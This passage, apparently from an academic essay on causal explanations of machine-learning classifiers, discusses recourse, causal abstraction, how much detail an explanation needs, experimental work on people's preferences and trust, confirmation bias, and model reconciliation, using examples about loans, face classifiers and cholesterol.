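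Following the advice can change the outcome being predicted as well as the classifier's inputs. An applicant who learns to manage money may become more likely to repay, and the lender may then want to retrain its model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models both effects, but it assumes a structural causal model is available and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

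### Whether a classifier has causes at all

So far we have treated the program's inputs as causes of its output. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman objects that this is, strictly speaking, a mistake. A trained classifier is a mathematical function, and the same classifier can run on many different computers. Electrical events in a chip cause one another, but people who ask for an explanation want to know about the function, which contains no causes.

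The usual explanations still have some value. An output depends on its input in that a different input could have given a different output, and we can check this by running the program. Buijsman finds that changes to a classifier's inputs meet every condition on a standard list for interventions, once we remove the word "cause" from the conditions. So researchers can still use structural equations to describe classifiers.

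Buijsman has to account for why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse. Equations can be read both ways, and some recourse methods start from a desired output and calculate the closest input that gives it. He answers that any computer running the program must carry out the earlier steps before the later ones, so values in later steps can't affect values in earlier ones. This seems right, though it bases the direction of explanation on the physical causes he had set aside.

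He also describes explanations that have no such direction. For example, a theorem shows that three common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, except in special cases such as when the groups have equal base rates. The theorem explains why a classifier that is perfectly fair by one definition fails another, and an expert's causal model would add nothing to that explanation.

Baron (2023) thinks that classifiers contain causes, and *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* asks whether ordinary counterfactual explanations identify them. He explicitly means causes inside the model, not in the world. For him, an input is a cause of a verdict if some change to that input alone would change the verdict. He also allows groups of inputs to count as causes, and concludes that a counterfactual explanation always identifies at least one cause.

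A counterfactual explanation may leave out some causes of a decision, because it reports only the smallest changes that would reverse it. Baron imagines a dishonest bank that measures changes so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income or savings. Its explanations would never mention race, even if race had contributed to the decision. He therefore proposes giving people a list of all the causes, which they could use to contest the decision, and a list of practical changes they could make to get a better one next time. He acknowledges that nobody has shown that the full list of causes is feasible to compute. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million groups of inputs to check.

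The lender's program shows a flaw in Baron's account of groups. He calls an input part of a cause if changing it alone has no effect but changing it together with others does. The program ignores the test result, so changing it alone doesn't change the score, but changing it together with savings does. The test result would therefore count as part of a cause. The definition also needs to require that changing the group would have no effect if any member were left out.

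The two philosophers disagree about what to call the dependence of outputs on inputs. Both would study it by changing inputs and running the program, so neither gives the auditor a reason to consult an expert on savings or ageing.

### Where the expert's model is needed

In the March 2026 position paper, Karimi argues that all of these questions need a true causal model. His necessity theorem states that any model that differs from the true one in even one equation will answer at least one of his six questions wrongly. The proof assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Also, a model that gets one question wrong may still get the others right. For example, someone who has the arrow between knowledge and savings backwards will give the applicant bad advice but can still describe the program's rule perfectly.

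Karimi proves that a hidden common cause can distort what we infer from records. An auditor studying how a classifier turns inputs into outputs faces this problem if she has only records. If she can run the classifier, she chooses the inputs herself, so nothing hidden can influence them. Karimi assigns questions about how a classifier works to a causal model of the classifier, and questions about bias in its environment to a causal model of the world. He also concedes that explanations based on correlations may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

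His case is stronger when conditions change. He argues that a change in the environment usually alters one causal mechanism and leaves the rest intact, so causal explanations stay valid where correlations no longer hold. Suppose the government starts teaching everyone about personal finance. If knowledge raises savings, the forecaster can keep predicting scores from test results. If savings raise knowledge, test results will improve but scores won't, so the forecaster's predictions will be too high.

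We therefore don't need the expert's model to find out how a program treats the entries on a form, or to predict its decisions while people keep behaving as before. We do need it to give advice, to forecast what will happen after conditions change, and to answer any question about how a person's life would have gone if something had been different, including whether the young woman would have been labelled "old" if she had been old. A causal graph is enough for averages, but answering a question about one person also requires the functions that determine each variable from its causes.

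Some complaints raise questions about both the model and the world. Suppose a program that doesn't read gender refuses a woman a loan, and she suspects discrimination. An auditor can show that the program would give a man with the same entries the same answer. She may still have been refused because she is a woman, if employers paid her less for that reason and left her with smaller savings. To find that out, someone has to model how gender affects pay and savings.

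## Matching the level of detail to the explainee's causal picture

Anyone who models how gender affects savings has to decide how many steps to include. A single arrow from gender to savings might be enough, or the model could also show occupation, hourly pay and time off to look after children. Both models would describe the same society, but the one with a single arrow would be more abstract, since it divides the world more coarsely and leaves out more intermediate steps. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the right level depends on how the explainee already understands the subject.

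### The matching argument

Their argument takes only a few lines, and they offer it as a reason not to assume that a complex model with few assumptions is always better than a simple one. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. People interpret an explanation through their own causal picture of the subject.
2. That picture is "imprecise but not false".
3. A causal model can leave out detail and still be true.
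4. If an explanation model is about as coarse as the explainee's picture, she will therefore understand it as its makers intended, and what she understands will be true.
5. So the explanation model should be about as coarse as her picture.

Miller's survey supports the first premise, at least in finding that people look for causes in explanations. Bjøru and colleagues assume the second. Many people have false beliefs about causes, which creates separate problems, but the argument has difficulties even for someone whose causal picture contains no mistakes.

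People often ask for an explanation because their own causal picture isn't detailed enough, and a model with no more detail than that may not help them. A single model also can't match everyone's picture, since a dermatologist, for example, knows far more than most people about how skin ages. The framework isn't designed for a particular explainee, so anyone who uses it would have to guess whose picture to match.

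### Total and direct effects

We can test the third premise with some arithmetic. Suppose ageing changes a face in two ways, and a classifier combines them into a score for looking old:

grey hair = 0.5 × age

wrinkles = 0.8 × age

score = 2 × grey hair + wrinkles

If a person were ten years older, she would have 5 more points of grey hair and 8 more of wrinkles, and her score would be 18 points higher. The total effect of age is therefore 1.8 points per year, and it stays the same however much of the process the explanation model includes. The direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through other variables in the model, so it changes as we add variables.

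| Concepts in the model | Equation for the score | Direct effect of age | Effect through other concepts | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.8 × age | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Age and grey hair | 0.8 × age + 2 × grey hair | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Age, grey hair and wrinkles | 2 × grey hair + wrinkles | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If we had added wrinkles before grey hair, the direct effect in the middle row would have been 1.

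Bjøru and colleagues describe the same pattern for their photographs and conclude that only the total effect is a consistent measure. This counts against explanation models that treat concepts as independent, because they capture only the direct effect. In the CelebA experiment, the independent model and the full model gave very similar figures for how often ageing would have changed the verdict for young people. But wrinkles were not in the vocabulary, so the image generator could add them whenever it made a face older, and their influence counted as a direct effect of age. If the researchers had added wrinkles to the vocabulary, the independent model's figure would probably have fallen, even with the same classifier and faces.

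A coarse model can be right about a total effect but still hide what the explainee most needs to know. Suppose a different classifier calculates its score as 2 × grey hair − 1.25 × wrinkles. Each year of age then adds 1 point through hair and removes 1 point through wrinkles, so the total effect is 0. A model that includes only age would correctly show that being older makes no difference to the score. Most people would wrongly conclude from this that the classifier ignores signs of ageing.

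The woman who suspects that a lender discriminated against her also needs the total effect of gender split into its parts, so she can tell whether to blame the lender or her employers.

### When a coarser model stays true

Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, set out conditions under which a coarse causal model and a detailed one can describe the same system. They give several definitions, some stricter than others, built around one requirement. We intervene in the detailed model and then simplify the result. We then start again, simplifying first and making the matching intervention in the coarse model. Both routes must lead to the same result:

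simplified (detailed model after the intervention) = coarse model after the matching intervention

In the example with hair and wrinkles, suppose we set a person's age to 60 in the detailed model. She then gets 30 points of grey hair, 48 of wrinkles and a score of 108. If we leave out hair and wrinkles, we are left with an age of 60 and a score of 108. The coarse model gives the same score, 1.8 × 60 = 108, so it passes.

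However, the coarse model passes only for interventions it can express. If she dyes her hair and the grey falls to 0, her score drops to 48. The coarse model has no variable for hair, so it can't represent the dye, and anyone relying on it would still expect 108. It is therefore suitable for a person who wants to know how growing older affects her score, but not for someone deciding whether to dye her hair.

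*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) applies the same requirement to neural networks, treating the network as the detailed model and the explanation as the coarse one. The experiments on Alpaca and GPT-2 tested whether explanations met this requirement. The paper also shows that a modeller can build a standard type of coarse model by leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of the same variable.

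Merging variables can fail even when no cause is missing. The philosophers Spirtes and Scheines give a well-known example about cholesterol, which blood carries in two main forms, LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it, though it is now doubtful that raising HDL protects anyone. Suppose each unit of LDL adds 2 points to a person's risk score and each unit of HDL removes 1. Someone with 3 units of LDL and 1 of HDL is considering two diets.

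| | LDL | HDL | Total cholesterol | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Diet that raises LDL | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Diet that raises HDL | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In a coarse model that contains only total cholesterol, both diets are the same intervention, a rise from 4 to 5. The model therefore gives one risk score for both, but the correct score is 7 for one diet and 4 for the other. If half of all people follow each diet, the model could predict the average, 5.5, which would be wrong for everybody. Merging LDL and HDL would have been harmless if both had added 2 points per unit, because risk would then have been twice the total, whatever the mix.

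This is a difficulty for the matching argument. Many people think of cholesterol as one substance that is bad for the heart. Their picture seems imprecise rather than plainly false, but no causal model that coarse gives the right answer for both diets. An explanation that matched their picture would therefore mislead them.

Merging the values of a variable caused a similar problem in the CelebA experiment. The labels divide people only into young and old, and the image generator learned to draw a typical member of each group. When it keeps a face "young" and changes something else, it may make a teenager look older and someone approaching middle age look younger. Bjøru and colleagues warn that this matters most for people the classifier misclassified.

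The thirty-five-year-old man whom a classifier labelled "old" is a case of this kind. Suppose we test whether his glasses were responsible by generating a picture of him without them. The generator removes the glasses but also smooths his skin, so he looks ten years younger and the label changes to "young". We would then blame the glasses for a change that his smoother skin had caused. Treating age as either "young" or "old" suits the way people talk, but it is too coarse for this test. Bjøru and colleagues assume that such side effects were negligible for the photographs they chose, but expect that they wouldn't be in general.

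### Weighing detail against its cost

A coarse model that is safe for one purpose can therefore be misleading for another. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) argue in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I’ll tell you what you value* that detail takes memory and effort, so people prefer a coarse causal model unless it loses information that would improve their decisions. The more valuable the lost information, the more willing people are to accept a complicated model.

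They illustrate this with invented results from a mathematics test. The last two columns show whether each type of school provides an adequate education, depending on the pass rate someone demands.

| Type of school | Pupils who pass | Adequate at 50%? | Adequate at 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority white, few recent immigrants | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Majority non-white, few recent immigrants | 45% | No | Yes |
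| Majority white, many recent immigrants | 25% | No | No |
| Majority non-white, many recent immigrants | 10% | No | No |

One teacher summarizes the results by saying that attending a school with few recent immigrants improves performance. Another says that attending a majority-white school with few recent immigrants improves it. For someone who demands 30 per cent, the simpler claim loses nothing useful, because both types of school with few recent immigrants meet that threshold and the other two types do not. For someone who demands 50 per cent, the simpler claim hides that one of the two types with few recent immigrants falls short.

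Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better a person can expect to do if she learns it before choosing. Suppose the four types of school are equally common, and a county wants to send extra teachers to every inadequate school and no others. With the full table, the county gets every decision right under either threshold. If it knows only how many recent immigrants each school has, it still gets every decision right at 30 per cent, so the missing detail has no value there. At 50 per cent, it can't tell the two types with few recent immigrants apart and gets half of those decisions wrong, so the missing detail would correct a quarter of all its decisions.

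### What the experiments found

In the same paper, Kinney and Lombrozo report four experiments with about 1,300 people, using the schools and two similar stories about bicycles and swimming classes. The first experiment changed the school figures slightly. The pass rate was 10 per cent in schools with many recent immigrants, whether or not they were majority-white. In schools with few recent immigrants, it was 60 per cent if they were majority-white and 60, 55 or 45 per cent if they were not, depending on the participant. People chose which of two causal graphs a teacher would use to represent the results. They picked the coarse graph most often when it lost no information, and less often as it lost more.

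People also readily saw causes in a table that showed only correlations. When they could revise the graph to show the link between type of school and results as merely an association, only 11 per cent did so. The other 89 per cent chose a graph in which the type of school affected the results. This further supports the first premise of the matching argument, but it is also a reason to be cautious about it.

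In the next experiment, people learned which threshold the county used and picked the best claim for its report. They chose the detailed claim more often when the threshold was 50 per cent than when it was 30. The researchers then reversed the question, showing 147 people the table and the two teachers' claims and asking which teacher was more likely to think that 30 per cent was enough. Sixty-eight per cent named the teacher who made the simpler claim, compared with the half or so expected if people had inferred nothing from the claims' detail. In the last experiment, people used a teacher's claim and threshold to make reasonable guesses about the figures she had seen.

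The 68 per cent is good evidence that listeners can infer a speaker's values from the detail she chooses, but the question made this easier. Listeners knew from the question that the teachers disagreed about a threshold, and they had only two teachers to choose between. Outside the experiment, a listener would have to think of the speaker's values without a prompt. The 63 per cent result for the bicycle story alone was also not statistically significant.

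In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, another 2024 paper, Kinney and Lombrozo test the theory further in six experiments. Two concern an imaginary insect that often develops blue wings if its larvae grow up in a warm tank, but hardly ever does if they grow up in a cold one. People rated how good it would be to say that a warm tank causes blue wings, and how good to say that a warm, humid tank does.

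| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Blue wings in warm, dry tanks | People who rated the simpler claim higher |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 36% |
| 85% | 70% | 21% |
| 98% | 70% | 10% |
| 55% | 55% | 39% |
| 85% | 55% | 10% |
| 98% | 55% | 2% |

Support for the simpler claim fell as humidity mattered more, which the theory predicts. When humidity made no difference, the simpler claim had the higher average rating, but well under half of the participants rated it above the detailed one, so people seem to prefer simplicity only mildly when detail is useless. It made little difference whether the simpler claim merged two values of a cause or left out a background condition, so people seem to judge both kinds of simplification by what each one loses.

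Another experiment added a decision, in which people had to stock a pharmacy with headache medicines that worked for a required share of patients. One type of an ingredient worked for at least 85 per cent of patients and another type for 70 per cent. When the required share was 50 per cent, people rated the claim that the ingredient relieves headaches about as highly as the claim that named the better type. When it was 80 per cent, they clearly preferred the claim that named the type. The researchers excluded 408 people for failing comprehension checks and kept only 372, though they report similar patterns with everyone included. In a follow-up with far fewer exclusions, 400 people wrote their own summaries, which also contained more detail when the decision required it.

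The last experiment was a game in which people bought a note card about the strength of various remedies. When the simple and detailed cards cost the same, a large majority bought the detailed one. When the detailed card cost 20 per cent more, many switched to the simple card, especially if it left out little information. But in another version of the experiment, price had an effect while the amount of information left out had no significant effect.

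There is fairly strong evidence, from several kinds of task, that people want more detail when a decision depends on it. The evidence on how finely they weigh the amount of information lost is weaker. The participants in the schools study were all in the United States, had only a few minutes to think about simple invented systems, and did not have to judge a classifier.

For explanations of classifiers, the theory suggests that the explainee's decision is a better guide to the level of detail than her causal picture, which is the standard in the matching argument. Two people may have the same coarse picture of cholesterol, but only the one choosing between diets needs to hear about LDL and HDL. The explainee's picture is still a sensible place to start, because it shows which words and links she will understand.

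### No level of detail is neutral

Choosing a simplification that is harmless only for some decisions favours the people who face those decisions. A county report that mentions only recent immigrants serves readers who think a 30 per cent pass rate is enough. Even if everything in it is true, readers who want 50 per cent would not learn that majority-non-white schools with few recent immigrants fall short, and parents at those schools would have a weaker case for more help.

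Adding detail also shows readers what the speaker considers worth tracking. Kinney and Lombrozo point out that listeners may object on moral grounds to the values that a claim about race seems to convey, but that someone may also mention race to find and correct an inequality. Under their theory, a listener can infer that a speaker values some piece of information, but not why.

Leaving race out of a summary omits useful information even when race makes no difference. When pass rates were the same whatever a school's racial composition, many people mentioned race in their summaries to say that it didn't matter.

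A bank faces the same choice when it explains why it refused an applicant. It can say that her savings were too low, or add that women with her qualifications tend to earn less and so save less. The shorter explanation suits someone deciding how much more to save, but leaves out what a campaigner for equal pay would want. Readers may also infer that the bank doesn't care about unequal pay, even if its engineers limited the vocabulary only to make the calculation manageable. Publishing the full causal model wouldn't prevent this, because readers could easily miss the relevant link among dozens of others. The bank could say which decisions it had in mind when it chose the level of detail, and offer a different explanation to people who face other decisions.

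### Missing causes and trust

People also judge an explanation by whether it includes the causes they expect. Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022), in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, showed 150 people small causal diagrams on eight subjects, such as why hair turns grey. Some diagrams were complete. Others lacked either the cause that people in a pilot study had mentioned most often (ageing, for grey hair) or the one they had mentioned least often (illness). Participants rated their trust in each diagram from 0 to 6.

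| Diagram | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Least familiar cause missing | 4.50 |
| Complete | 4.27 |
| Most familiar cause missing | 3.95 |

Leaving a familiar cause out of a diagram reduced people's trust, while leaving out an unfamiliar one increased it. People also found the diagrams without the unfamiliar cause easier to understand and more compatible with what they already knew. When asked why a familiar cause was missing, they blamed the designer's lack of knowledge 29 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for an unfamiliar one.

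A second experiment, with 149 people and longer causal chains, removed one step from a chain. Ratings hardly changed, whether the missing step was at the start of the chain or next to the effect. Average trust was 3.95 for complete diagrams and 3.94 and 3.90 for the shortened ones. People most often explained the gap by saying that the rest of the diagram implied the missing step.

Shortening a chain therefore looks like a good way to simplify, since it leaves the total effect of the remaining causes unchanged and people don't seem to mind. But removing an unfamiliar cause can hide a fault. If a classifier judges age partly from ties or the background of a photograph, few people would expect to see that in an explanation, and they might trust the explanation more if its makers left it out. A developer looking for faults needs to see it above everything else. The ratings measure only what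 people thought of the diagrams, so we don't know whether the diagrams they trusted would have helped them decide anything.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest keeping factors that people expect to matter in a diagram even when they have no effect, and showing that they are not causes. Their example is cold air, which many people think causes colds. For a classifier that ignores glasses, an explanation could show glasses with no arrow to the verdict. The explainee would then know that somebody had considered glasses.

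### Explanation as conversation

In the matching argument, the explainee's causal picture is a fixed standard that the explanation should meet. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start instead from how people talk to one another. They hold that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and they build a formal account from the theory of how a cooperative speaker chooses what to say. They argue that the familiar virtues of good explanations follow from this account, and so do some of the ways social norms affect people's causal judgements.

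On this view, the explanation should fill the gap between what the listener knows and what she wants to work out, so it needn't resemble her existing picture. For example, an adult who asks about the crude classifier that calls every grey-haired person old already knows that ageing turns hair grey. She needs to hear only that the classifier uses hair colour, while a small child might also need to hear about ageing. If the explanation were matched to the listener's picture instead, the child would get the simpler one, because her picture is coarser.

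The account fits the findings about schools quite well. Kinney and Lombrozo acknowledge that many of their results are what we would expect from the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. They think this rule doesn't fully explain the preference for coarse models, partly because people also showed it when choosing graphs.

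Most explanations of classifiers aren't conversations, however. A lender may send the same wording to thousands of applicants without knowing what any of them already believes, and the applicants can't easily ask follow-up questions. Listeners also assume that a speaker has told them whatever matters. The bank in Baron's example would be exploiting that assumption by arranging its explanations so that they never mentioned race.

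### Explanation by beliefs and reasons

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) favors explanations at a level of description that almost everybody already understands. We explain one another's decisions by citing beliefs and reasons, without mentioning neurons, and he thinks explanations of complex classifiers should work in much the same way. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Critics complain that explainable AI puts ease of understanding ahead of completeness, but Zerilli replies that this is broadly the right approach.

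An explanation of this kind might be that the classifier labelled the man old because of his grey hair. Nobody needs to measure the explainee's causal picture first or model how hair ages. The lender could send everyone the same explanation, and most people would understand it.

But describing a classifier in terms of reasons is also a way of simplifying it, and we can test that description like any other coarse model. If grey hair was the reason, changing the man's hair colour should change the verdict, and the same should hold for similar faces. An explanation that passed this test would be true, though incomplete.

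Readers are likely to infer more from the explanation than it states. Someone who judged people's ages by their grey hair would usually make an exception for an obvious wig, because she would know why grey hair is a sign of age. The crude classifier makes no such exception, but a reader who pictures it as a human judge will expect it to.

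## When the expert or the explainee is wrong about causes

A reader who expects the grey-hair classifier to make an exception for a wig has a false picture of it, and changing the amount of detail in the explanation won't fix that. The matching argument excludes such cases because it rests on the assumption that the explainee's causal picture is "imprecise but not false". The case for expert-specified models similarly depends on the expert's causal picture being right. An explanation can correct an explainee's mistake, but one based on an expert's mistake repeats it to every reader.

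### Matching the detail or the content

Suppose a lender's program refuses a woman a loan because her postcode is on a list of areas where many borrowers have defaulted. She earns 28,000 a year and assumes her income was too low, but with the same income and a different postcode, she would have got the loan.

She thinks one familiar cause led directly to the refusal. The lender can explain the decision just as simply by telling her that the program refused her because of her postcode, and would have approved her on her present income if she lived elsewhere. She will understand this explanation, and if she believes it, it will correct her mistake.

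The lender could also give her an explanation that fits what she already believes, by telling her that the program approves people with higher incomes more often. This might be true, since people in the listed areas may earn less than other applicants. But she would take it as the reason for her refusal, and might work overtime for a year before the program refused her again.

Bjøru and colleagues warn that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it confirms what they expected, and that this creates a bias if it influences which explanations they receive. A lender could introduce this bias unintentionally by showing applicants several explanations of the same decisions and keeping the ones they rate as clearest. Applicants who expect income to matter more than postcode may give higher ratings to explanations that mention income. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes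 a similar danger when language models explain their own answers, citing two studies from 2026 in which people often found these explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

### Whether people favour explanations they expect

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support one's existing beliefs. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to diagnose themselves, draws on a review by the psychologist Nickerson, who considers the bias largely unintentional. A patient may become surer of her own diagnosis when the AI agrees with it, even if other diagnoses remain plausible, and may discount the AI's advice when it disagrees.

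To see how much an explanation adds to this, researchers have to change the explanation while keeping the verdict the same. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) did so with 242 adults in the United States. Participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from that person's age and education. They also saw an AI prediction and an explanation of which feature had influenced it more, both invented by the researchers.

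In the main group, 70 people said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. If the AI predicts a high income for a young person with a master's degree, an explanation that highlights education fits both beliefs, while one that highlights age fits neither, because it implies that being young raises income.

| AI's prediction | Highlighted feature | How often the 70 people agreed |
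|---|---|---|
| What they would have guessed | Education | 90.71% |
| What they would have guessed | Age | 83.57% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.00% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.14% |

The predictions are the same in the first two rows, so comparing them shows the effect of the explanation. Agreement was 7 points higher when the explanation fitted people's beliefs, which is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but amounts to about 10 judgements out of 140. Chen and colleagues point out that the much larger drop in the lower rows isn't evidence about explanations, since people who ignored the explanations would also have rejected predictions they thought wrong.

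People therefore seem to favour explanations they expect, but in this experiment it mattered far more whether they expected the verdict. When they did, they usually accepted the verdict even if the reason given contradicted their stated beliefs. Our applicant already thinks her income was too low for a loan, so she may accept the refusal without paying much attention to the reason.

Another 106 people saw the same cases with the features renamed A and B, so they had little basis for judging the AI. They agreed with the AI 70.64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.32 per cent for the main group. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because half the predictions contradicted what most people believe about education and income.

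Prior beliefs can also help people notice a model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues prove that people can learn how a model behaves from an explanation derived only from that model, but can't use it to tell when a prediction is wrong unless they have relevant beliefs of their own. In their example, an alien who knows no human language learns that the word "basketball" made a classifier file an article under sports. The alien now knows something about the classifier but can't tell whether the article is about sports. By contrast, a loan officer who knows that neighbours can differ widely in how reliably they repay has reason to question a refusal based on postcode.

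Such beliefs can also lead people to reject a correct prediction. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, because people paid to invent reviews of Chicago hotels were less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most readers would see no sense in this and would distrust a classifier that relied on the word. A conflict between an explanation and someone's beliefs doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

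### Whether explanations change false beliefs

Explanations can change what people believe about causes, though not always for the better. Tešić and Hahn found that people who saw counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions formed unjustified causal beliefs. The study also included a group who saw only the predictions and a group who weren't told about any AI system, and comparing the groups showed that the predictions alone didn't account for these beliefs.

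Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied people who saw LIME explanations of individual predictions. Participants changed how much weight they gave each piece of information, but they adjusted their beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. In a later version of the work, Bauer et al. (2023) report that this unevenness can let misconceptions persist and even accumulate. They also report that the changes affect how people behave in related tasks without AI help.

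Contradicting a belief can also make decisions worse. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model that predicted which jobseekers risked long-term unemployment. The counsellors made poorer decisions when the explanation showed a feature they held a conflicting belief about. The researchers think such a feature draws attention away from other relevant ones. If so, naming the postcode may not be enough to correct our applicant, and the lender might do better to explain why the program uses it as well.

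More recent studies suggest that people often don't change their minds. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found that people considered explanations with conflicting parts useful, even though they didn't become better at spotting misinformation. The researchers suspected that people were picking out the parts they agreed with. If so, people who saw conflicting explanations should have been especially reluctant to revise their first answers and more confident in them, but there was no strong evidence of this. People mostly kept their first answers whatever explanation they saw, which looks more like inertia than a preference for confirming explanations. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in preliminary results, that confirmation bias persisted in people's beliefs and that working with an AI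 didn't significantly change it.

People may also avoid an explanation they suspect they won't like. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to help them decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants overrode it more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were framed as purely financial. A lender's staff may therefore keep believing that income decides everything because they would rather not know that postcodes matter too.

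Even people who read an explanation carefully may fill its gaps with guesses. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), seven participants assumed that the features in the smallest change that would reverse a decision had also mattered most to the original decision. A program that weighs income and postcode might reject an applicant it would have approved on a slightly higher income. Readers who made the same assumption would conclude that income had counted most against her, even if her postcode had counted for much more.

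Some people change their minds when they see an AI's explanation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes a participant who saw an AI predict that someone was a professor and highlight medical words as the reason. The participant realised that the person "could be medical professor" and accepted the prediction. But people could invent such a story just as easily for a wrong prediction.

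### Finding the smallest correction

One way to correct a false belief is to work out where it differs from the truth and tell the person only what she needs to know. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) develops this method for robots. One of its examples is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think that step of the plan is pointless. The program compares the robot's model of the task with the person's, and searches for the smallest true correction to the person's model that would make the plan the best one according to that model. In Fetch's case, the correction is that the robot has to tuck in its arm before moving.

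*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that this approach doesn't depend on how the models are represented. It can therefore be used for other kinds of decisions. Say the lender's program refuses anyone with a listed postcode or an income below 20,000, and approves everyone else. The applicant believes it refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000 and ignores postcodes. Her neighbour believes the same, but he earns 35,000 and the program has refused him too.

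To explain a refusal, the system first checks whether the refusal follows from the person's model. If it doesn't, the system tries corrections to the model one at a time, then in pairs and so on, until the refusal follows. Every correction has to bring the person's model closer to the program's real rules.

| What the lender says | Applicant on 28,000 would expect | Neighbour on 35,000 would expect |
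|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refusal | Approval |
| The income limit is 20,000 | Approval | Approval |
| The program refuses listed postcodes | Refusal | Refusal |
| Both | Refusal | Refusal |

This works well for the neighbour. Learning the true income limit wouldn't help him understand the refusal, so the system gives him information about the postcodes. But the applicant gets no explanation, because the basic method only explains decisions that surprise people, and her false belief happened to lead her to expect a refusal.

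Chakraborti and colleagues also define a stricter kind of explanation, which must still work whatever else the person later learns about the system. Saying nothing fails this test, because the refusal would stop making sense to the applicant if she learned that the income limit was 20,000. The system would therefore tell her about the postcodes. She would still believe the limit was 30,000 and think that moving house wouldn't help. For people who want to reverse a decision, we could require the corrected model to predict what would have changed it. The applicant would then need to be told about both the income limit and the postcodes.

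The original method assumes that the person's model is available in the same format as the system's, and that she can work out what her model implies as well as the system can. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that people aren't perfectly rational in this way, but says that studies have still found the explanations useful in many situations. Also, several corrections to her model may tie for smallest, and people don't value them equally.

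A lender could learn about an applicant's causal model by asking why she thinks the program refused her. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people expect an AI to reason as they would, and that they compare its explanation with the one they would have given. If so, her answer would show what the lender needs to correct.

When someone's beliefs are unknown, the system can look for an explanation that works for every likely set of beliefs, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes. The postcode rule explains the refusal whatever an applicant thinks about income, so the lender could tell everyone in the listed areas about it without asking them anything. The lender needs to know more about a particular person only to decide what else to correct and what to leave out.

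All this assumes that the system's model is right. Anyone who can run the lender's program can check its rules. But an expert's causal model of the world may be wrong, and a system that corrects people's beliefs to match it may then replace a true belief with a false one.

### Does gender cause smiling?

The arrow from gender to smiling in the CelebA graph shows how much an explanation can depend on an expert's judgement. Suppose 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men in a photograph collection are smiling, and a classifier labels a face attractive exactly when the person is smiling. If it labels a smiling woman attractive, the expert's decision to include the arrow can change the answer to whether it would have done so if she had been a man.

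One expert thinks women are naturally more inclined to smile. Another thinks women smile more because other people expect them to. In a model with only gender and smiling, both experts would draw the same arrow from gender to smiling. If we also assume that being a woman never stops anyone from smiling, 40 per cent of people would smile whether they were men or women, and 20 per cent would smile only if they were women. The probability that this woman would have lost the label if she had been a man is therefore 20/60, or 1/3.

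A third expert thinks that men and women smile equally often, but that picture editors prefer smiling photographs of women and have no such preference for photographs of men. This expert would draw no arrow from gender to smiling. In this model, the woman would still have been smiling if she had been a man, so the probability is 0.

The first two experts agree on the number but interpret it differently. For the second, "if she had been a man" must mean "if people had treated her as a man while she was growing up", and the gap between the sexes might shrink if people's expectations changed. If the third expert is right, the classifier would call men and women attractive equally often outside the collection, and anyone who objects to the gap should object to the choice of photographs.

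Bjøru and colleagues made another debatable judgement when they ruled out any direct link between smiling and having a big nose. A broad smile can make a nose look wider in a photograph, even though it doesn't change the person's actual nose. Elsewhere in the same graph, they did take appearances into account, by letting make-up affect whether a nose looks pointy. According to their model, adding a smile would change the verdict to "attractive" with probability 0.242 for young women whom the classifier had labelled unattractive. If smiling also made noses look bigger, that figure would probably be lower, because this classifier tends to count big noses against women.

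They used only one graph for each classifier, so their results don't show how much a second expert's explanations would differ. The makers of an explanation could ask several experts to draw graphs separately and then calculate the answer under each graph, much as Li and colleagues did when advising mortgage applicants. Many disagreements wouldn't matter. For example, whether gender affects smiling makes no difference to what would happen if someone's hair turned grey. That disagreement only affects questions in which we change a person's gender, or something that influences it.

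### Language models as causal experts

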